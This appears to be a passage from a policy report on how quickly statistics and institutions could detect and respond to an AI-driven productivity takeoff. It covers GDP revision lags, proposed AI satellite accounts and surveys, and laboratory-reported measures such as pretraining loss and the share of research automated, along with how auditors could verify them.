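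Economists have since built models that should detect changes faster. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), Kahn and Rich of the New York Fed described one that estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period. It uses wages and household consumption as well as productivity, since all three should follow the same trend in the long run. Their earlier paper had found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify a change. The detection formula suggests why. Productivity growth rose by about 1.6 points in the 1990s, while the standard deviation of quarterly growth since 1947 was nearly 4 points. Confirming the rise would therefore have taken 39 quarters, but the surge lasted only about 32.

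When Kahn and Rich ran their model on the data available in each year of the 1990s, the results showed a clear change by 1998 and an almost certain one by 1999, within two years of the date they give for the shift. But they designed the model after the surge, so they already knew what change it needed to detect.

The slowdown of the mid-2000s was a fairer test, and the result was messier. In the third quarter of 2005, the model's estimates began to point to a return to low growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised wage growth upward, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich put the probability of low growth below 5 percent and called the earlier warning a "false alarm". In *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), Kahn and Rich date the slowdown to 2005 and count it as another success for the model, because its 2007 estimates were close to those made with hindsight. But a government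 that followed the model would have issued a correct warning, withdrawn it about a year later, and then had to issue it again.

Revisions have also changed estimates of productivity growth in the AI years. With the data available in August 2024, the model still indicated slow productivity growth. In September BEA revised its accounts back to 2018, and by November the model gave a 41 percent probability of high growth, with the increase starting in early 2023. Revisions to hours can matter as much as revisions to output. Capital Economics, a consultancy, noted in March 2026 that downward revisions to 2025 payroll figures had raised estimated productivity growth for the first three quarters of that year.

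Experts still disagreed about the trend in 2026. In February, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth", Fortune (2026) reported. Three months later, the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) gave a 57 percent probability of a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity. The same model gave similarly unclear results when run on data up to 1997, although the 1990s surge had already begun. Unclear results in 2026 are therefore what one would expect either at the start of a surge or just before productivity growth falls back.

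### How much time the responses need

Central banks can act fastest. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year to set interest rates, although a change typically takes a year or more to have its full effect on the economy. Late recognition can still do harm. Kahn and Rich describe the widely held view that policymakers in the 1970s missed the productivity slowdown and so set rates too low, contributing to double-digit inflation. Because a central bank can reverse a mistaken rate change at its next meeting, it doesn't need to wait for conclusive evidence. If it accepted a 20 percent chance of a false alarm instead of 5 percent, it could confirm a 2-point acceleration in about 3 quarters instead of 6. In the 1990s, Federal Reserve officials did not wait for forecasters to agree. According to Kahn and Rich, they held off raising rates despite strong growth because they recognized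 the advances in technology.

Tax systems change much more slowly. If AI replaced many workers, governments that rely on taxing wages would need another source of revenue. The last complete overhaul of the US income tax took 33 months, from President Reagan's request for a plan in January 1984 to his signature in October 1986, and the new rates began to apply the following year.

Such a reform might come too late even if the takeoff were clearly visible in GDP. In the simple model where AI output triples every year, total output grows by 7, 20, 50 and then 100 percent in successive years. Suppose growth steps up each January and was 2 percent before the 7 percent year. First-quarter GDP for that year would show only part of the rise, but second-quarter GDP would show nearly all of it. BEA would publish the second-quarter figure at the end of July, 29 months before the doubling year begins.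 A reform that started as soon as that figure came out and took 33 months would become law four months into the doubling year.

Formal oversight of laboratories has moved faster. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before public release if developers agree (Newsday, 2026). By September 9, the government had a framework for these reviews but had not published it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Because the reviews are tied to public release, they might not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

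The White House accord with six AI and chip companies gives a more complete timeline. The companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force overseeing the accord adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force set the first deadlines on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must hire outside auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, four months after the signing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

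Four months is probably close to the shortest time such a response can take. The companies had already agreed to the goals, and nobody had to pass a law because the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Once the standards exist, auditors will need more time to examine the companies.

Confirming a 2-point acceleration from GDP takes about 22 months. That is seven quarters, the first of which shows only half the rise, plus a month for publication. An 8-point acceleration takes about 7 months to confirm. The response times in the table are assumptions: up to a month for a central bank to decide, a year for its decision to have most of its effect, and 36 months for a tax reform to pass and begin to apply.

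| Response | Decision and effect | Total after a 2-point rise | Total after an 8-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing interest rates | 13 months | 35 months | 20 months |
| Replacing wage taxes | 36 months | 58 months | 43 months |
| Setting standards for laboratories | 4 months | 26 months | 11 months |

For laboratories, most of the delay comes from waiting for GDP data, which could take far too long. If automated research compressed a year's progress into four months, laboratories would make almost three years' progress in the 11 months after even an 8-point rise. A government could save much more time by relying on faster evidence, such as the laboratories' own records, than by writing its standards more quickly.

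For taxes, most of the delay comes from the legislature, so preparing a reform in advance would save more time than better statistics. Congress could pass a law that takes effect automatically when labor's share of income falls below a set threshold, but the law would have to specify which estimate counts, because estimates are revised. With a threshold of 54 percent, the first estimate for the last quarter of 2025, 53.8 percent, would have triggered the new taxes, but the later revision to 54.4 percent would not have.

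## New statistics that would close the gaps

More detailed data could provide evidence of a takeoff sooner. But most of the new statistics that agencies and researchers have proposed would measure how AI spreads through ordinary firms. Very few would cover AI laboratories, where a takeoff could start and where existing statistics are least informative.

| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Who would do it | Status | Main cost |
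|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 System of National Accounts | Accounts mix AI with other software and leave out most data | National statistical agencies | Adopted in March 2025; target for use is 2029–30 | Recalculating decades of accounts |
| Experimental figures on the AI economy | No official total for US AI production | BEA | Promised for 2026 | Staff and private data |
| AI thematic account | No official total for UK AI production | Office for National Statistics | In development | Staff and new data |
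| Survey question on AI expenses | Surveys mix AI purchases with other software | Census Bureau | Planned for the 2025 survey; results unlikely before the second half of 2027 | Firms' time |
| Survey questions on hires and layoffs due to AI | Job figures don't show causes | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Proposed | Firms' time |
| Usage counts from AI providers | Surveys don't show how heavily firms use AI | Providers, under federal standards | Proposed | Writing standards and protecting company data |
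| Regular reports from laboratories | No statistic shows how far AI has automated AI research | Laboratories | Occasional and voluntary | Checking the figures and protecting trade secrets |

### The 2025 System of National Accounts

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for calculating GDP. Its 2025 edition classifies AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset.

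A separate line for AI would help because a broad category can hide a small part that is growing fast. Suppose a country's software investment rises from $700 billion to $770 billion, or 10 percent. If AI accounts for $50 billion of the first figure and $100 billion of the second, AI investment has doubled while other software investment has grown only 3 percent. British and EU accounts don't even separate software research from copies of finished software, a split that Coyle and Poquiz consider the least agencies should do.

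The new standard does less to improve valuation. It recommends valuing data at the cost of producing them, plus a mark-up for expected profit when the producer sells on the market. Coyle and Poquiz point out that valuing training data is circular, because the data become more valuable as the models that use them improve. Valuing data at cost would also miss most of a sudden gain in a laboratory's productivity, just as BEA's cost-based method for in-house research would.

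Countries will take years to implement the standard. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted it in March 2025, and the international target is for countries to start using it in 2029 or 2030. The previous edition, from 2008, recommended counting research as investment, and BEA made that change in 2013. A takeoff that began in 2027 could therefore be two or three years old before most countries had a separate figure for AI software.

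### How BEA compiles a satellite account

A satellite account can appear sooner, because it rearranges existing figures and leaves GDP unchanged. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Choose the product categories that belong to the subject.
2. Estimate the relevant share of each category, if the category also covers other things.
3. Use the supply and use tables to calculate the subject's output, value added, employment and pay in each industry.

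Suppose a software category has sales of $500 billion, value added of $300 billion, a payroll of $200 billion and a million workers. Outside data suggest that AI makes up 10 percent of sales. If analysts apply that percentage to the other three figures, they attribute $30 billion of value added, $20 billion of pay and 100,000 workers to AI.

This shortcut could hide a rise in capital's share of AI income, which a warning system would have to detect. If AI producers pay only $5 billion in wages, capital receives 83 percent of their value added, but the account would show the category's average of 33 percent. To find the true figure, BEA would need pay data from the AI producers themselves.

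The second step needs the most outside data, and each available source has drawbacks. A private firm sells a tracker of revenue from AI hardware, software and services, but Highfill and colleagues warn that such data can be expensive and require special funding. Financial reports from chip companies such as Nvidia are free, but they cover worldwide sales. Factories in Asia make most of the chips, so BEA would have to work out how much of the revenue came from American production.

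For software, BEA could use the employment and pay of data scientists, database architects and software testers as a proxy. It has used occupations this way in other satellite accounts. But if AI started doing these jobs, the proxy would show AI production falling. Highfill and colleagues suggest using the occupations to follow trends or check other estimates.

Measuring prices would also require outside data. BEA recently began doing this for cloud computing, using a private company's quality-adjusted prices, according to Highfill and colleagues in their longer 2025 paper. They generally prefer government surveys, which are more representative and have much higher response rates, but they warn that new government data on AI would take many years to collect and publish.

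### The American and British AI accounts

In a June blog post, BEA's director promised "groundbreaking experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy" by the end of 2026 (Arora 2026). As of November 23, BEA had not announced them on its blog. In September, BEA's *Digital Economy* research page listed seven papers and articles on AI but no AI account.

Arora said the figures would cover data-center construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities. Highfill and colleagues consider it debatable whether to include data-center construction. If the account includes it, the measured AI economy will grow during a building boom even if nobody buys what the models produce. Separate figures for construction and AI services would let analysts see which one the growth came from.

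The figures will also need a price index to show real growth. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey propose an official version of their AI island account. They find that better algorithms contributed more to the growth of AI output than new data centers or better hardware did. An account in current dollars could miss most of that gain.

Even a good account might be published too late and too irregularly to serve as a warning. The newest edition of BEA's digital economy account covers 2022 and came out in December 2023. BEA had listed no later edition by September 2026.

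Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has started similar work. Its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, dated September 2026, identifies several product categories relevant to AI but says ONS can't yet fully isolate AI's effect on the economy. ONS still follows the 2008 international standard, which does not explicitly mention AI.

ONS also has to decide where AI production takes place and who owns the assets involved. Suppose an American laboratory rents servers in a British data center and sells answers to customers in France. Britain's GDP includes the data center's rental income, but the income from the answers normally counts toward the GDP of the country where the laboratory's business is resident. An account of British AI production could therefore stay small even if Britain housed a large share of the world's AI computing. A count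 of servers would be more useful to a country that mainly wants to know how much AI capacity is within its borders.

### What to ask firms

Three sets of proposals call for more data on AI use. Coyle and Poquiz focus on purchases and tasks. Brookings wants usage data directly from AI providers. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, Goldschlag mostly proposes adding questions to existing US surveys.

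| Proposal | Questions for firms | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Poquiz | Which AI services do you buy, and how much do you spend on them? How long does each process take? | Workers' tasks and use of time |
| Brookings | Which tasks does AI automate or assist? How much do you spend on AI services? | Providers' counts of AI use by industry and region |
| Goldschlag | Do you use AI, and how intensively? How many people did you hire or lose because of it? | Tax and unemployment insurance records; AI companies' customer records |

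Purchases are the easiest of these to ask about, because firms keep invoices. The Census Bureau plans to ask about AI expenses in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, and the answers could show how AI services move between industries. But in mid-2026 the newest results were for 2023, so the 2025 answers will probably not appear before the second half of 2027.

The Census Bureau's biweekly Business Trends and Outlook Survey is far quicker, and Goldschlag would run its longer set of AI questions more often. But the results of such questions can depend heavily on their wording. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods and services to whether they used it in any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10 to 17 percent. A warning rule that treated the two questions as one series would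 have falsely signaled a surge in adoption.

Goldschlag also proposes adding a question to the monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey about how many hires and separations were due to AI. A bipartisan group of senators has asked for something similar. The answers would give a direct estimate of job losses, whereas today's surveys ask only whether employment rose or fell. Over 95 percent of firms in the biweekly survey said AI had not changed their employment, so a sharp drop in that share would be informative. But Goldschlag expects such self-assessments to become less reliable over time. A firm that has used AI for years and reorganized around it can't easily say how many people it would employ without it.

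Administrative records avoid that problem. State unemployment insurance systems already report millions of workers' earnings, hires and separations, and the Census Bureau publishes the results about nine months later. But the records don't include workers' occupations. Goldschlag proposes getting these from tax forms or having states collect them from employers, as Washington state has begun to do. Statisticians could then link the records to the surveys and compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. The data would be detailed enough to show whether AI is replacing a particular kind of worker, such as young programmers, even though the main household survey includes too few of them to tell.

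Brookings' main proposal, an AI Intensity Index, would take much less of firms' time. AI providers already count the tokens their models process so they can bill customers. They would convert these counts to a common unit and report totals by industry and region, under rules that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could write. Brookings suggests the index could give early warning of changes in particular jobs. If AI use in legal services suddenly rose, for example, demand for some legal workers might soon change.

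Token counts can rise without any rise in useful work. In the data Korinek and McKelvey used, answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so an index based on tokens would more than double annually even if firms kept asking the same number of questions. The providers' bills would also omit firms that run open-source models on their own servers. Most importantly for a software takeoff, a laboratory doesn't bill itself for its own research. The index would include that work only if the rules made laboratories report their internal use, preferably in a separate category.

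### Confidentiality, burden and budgets

New questions take up respondents' time. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey goes to as many as 850,000 businesses. If questions about AI took two minutes and every business answered, they would take about 28,000 hours a year. That is modest for a national economy, but the form has limited space and many other subjects to cover, and firms may stop answering long surveys. Response rates in the biweekly survey are already only 10 to 15 percent.

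More precise results cost much more, because the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of responses. If 1,000 firms in an industry respond and 18 percent use AI, the standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000), or 1.2 percentage points. To halve that error, an agency needs 4,000 responses. If its budget is fixed, it therefore has to choose between asking about AI in more detail and measuring AI use precisely in each industry and state.

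Small samples also create a confidentiality problem. If only two firms in a group answer, each can subtract its own figure from the published total and find the other's. The Census Bureau withholds figures that might reveal an individual firm's answers, which is one reason about 28 percent of the state-level observations in the biweekly survey are missing.

This would be a much bigger obstacle for statistics on laboratories, because five organizations dominate American AI development. An agency might have to withhold even the national total. The total could also hide the event that matters, a sharp increase at one laboratory. If five laboratories use equal amounts of computing for research and one doubles its use, the total rises only 20 percent.

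Statistical agencies also persuade firms to answer by promising to use the answers only for statistics, and US law generally bars them from giving an individual firm's data to a regulator. A Census Bureau employee who noticed one laboratory's research accelerating sharply could therefore not simply warn the rest of the government. Data on individual laboratories would instead have to go to a body with the authority to act on them. Collecting such data would take far less time than surveying 850,000 firms, but checking them would require access and technical skill that statistical agencies don't usually have.

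### What only laboratories can report

Three figures would fill most of the gap in official statistics on a software takeoff: how AI laboratories divide their computing power between research and customers, how much of the research is done by AI, and how fast the models are improving.

A statistic on how companies divide their computing among uses would show when they shift existing chips from serving customers to automated research, which investment and electricity figures can miss. Chip-hours would be a better unit than dollars because a company can set any price for its own computing. Splitting computing only into training and inference would not be enough, because automated researchers and customers' questions would both count as inference.

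The share of research done by AI is harder to define. According to Google DeepMind figures from October 2026, reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Research can seem almost fully automated or barely automated, depending on which figure is used.

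The second is closer to what limits the speed of research. Suppose every code change used to take the same amount of human time, human time is the only bottleneck, and AI now handles 12 percent of changes alone. The same staff can then complete 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14, times as many changes. At 50 percent, they could complete twice as many, and at 90 percent, ten times as many. The real gain is larger if AI also saves time on changes people still supervise, and smaller if experiments have to wait for chips. This share should still be published often because, under these assumptions, a rise from 80 to 90 percent would double the pace, while a rise from 10 to 20 percent would increase it by only an eighth.

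### OpenAI's record and DeepMind's report

A measure of how fast models improve would show whether all this automation was speeding up progress. OpenAI published one on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is a record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. The standard formula is

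loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens in the test and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. At 80 percent, its loss is 0.22.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing used to train it, would suggest a slowdown. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by 11 percent, a loss of 1.00 falls to 0.89 and then to 0.79. The second drop is smaller, even though it requires ten times as much computing.

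No official series showed anything comparable over the same months, so this is the best available example of what laboratory data could add. But it does not prove that AI research had begun to sustain its own acceleration. Faster growth in computing, better training data and better algorithms could each lower the loss, whether people or AI systems were responsible. OpenAI itself wrote that an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A lower loss on code also doesn't directly mean better research. And the test has to stay the same, because AI-written code may be easier for other AI systems to predict.

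DeepMind's report, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, and its internal index of capability had risen steadily. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing and organizational investment. Both companies' figures could be right, since they measure different things in different laboratories. An index of test scores may also barely move when loss falls quickly, or the reverse.

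DeepMind's own statements are hard to reconcile. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That might be consistent with steady progress if other sources of improvement had weakened, or the company might have changed its assessment within a month. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the underlying data.

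### Selective disclosure and verification

Voluntary reports are also weak evidence because the laboratory decides what to publish and when. It has a reason to show accelerating progress if it wants to attract investors, and to show the opposite if it fears regulation. If a laboratory tracks 20 independent measures and applies the Stanford tracker's 5 percent cut-off to each, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show an acceleration by luck. Publishing only that measure would mislead readers even though the figure was accurate.

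Timing matters as much. When OpenAI released its record, the faster improvement had already lasted most of a year. Despite its delays, GDP could confirm an 8-point acceleration in about seven months. Laboratory data will give an early warning only if companies report the same measures on a fixed schedule, such as monthly, even when nothing has changed.

Some of the figures would be fairly easy to verify. To check pretraining loss, an auditor could write a secret test, run it on a series of saved models, and compare the results with the laboratory's record. Total computing is hard to misstate by much, because chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity meters provide independent evidence. The purpose of that computing is easier to disguise, so an auditor would have to inspect the laboratory's job logs. To check the share of research done by AI, the auditor could draw a random sample of code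 changes and experiments and trace how much people contributed to each. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the share were near 50 percent.

Independent evaluators such as METR have the technical skill to do this work, but they depend on laboratories for access. When METR analyzed OpenAI's record, it tested what the published numbers implied but did not check the numbers themselves. A government body could demand access if Congress gave it the power, and could see each laboratory's results without publishing them. The outside auditors that the White House accord requires by December 31 could start sooner, but the companies choose and pay them. The accord's first standards deal with internal controls, so the task force would have to add these measures to the auditors' work.
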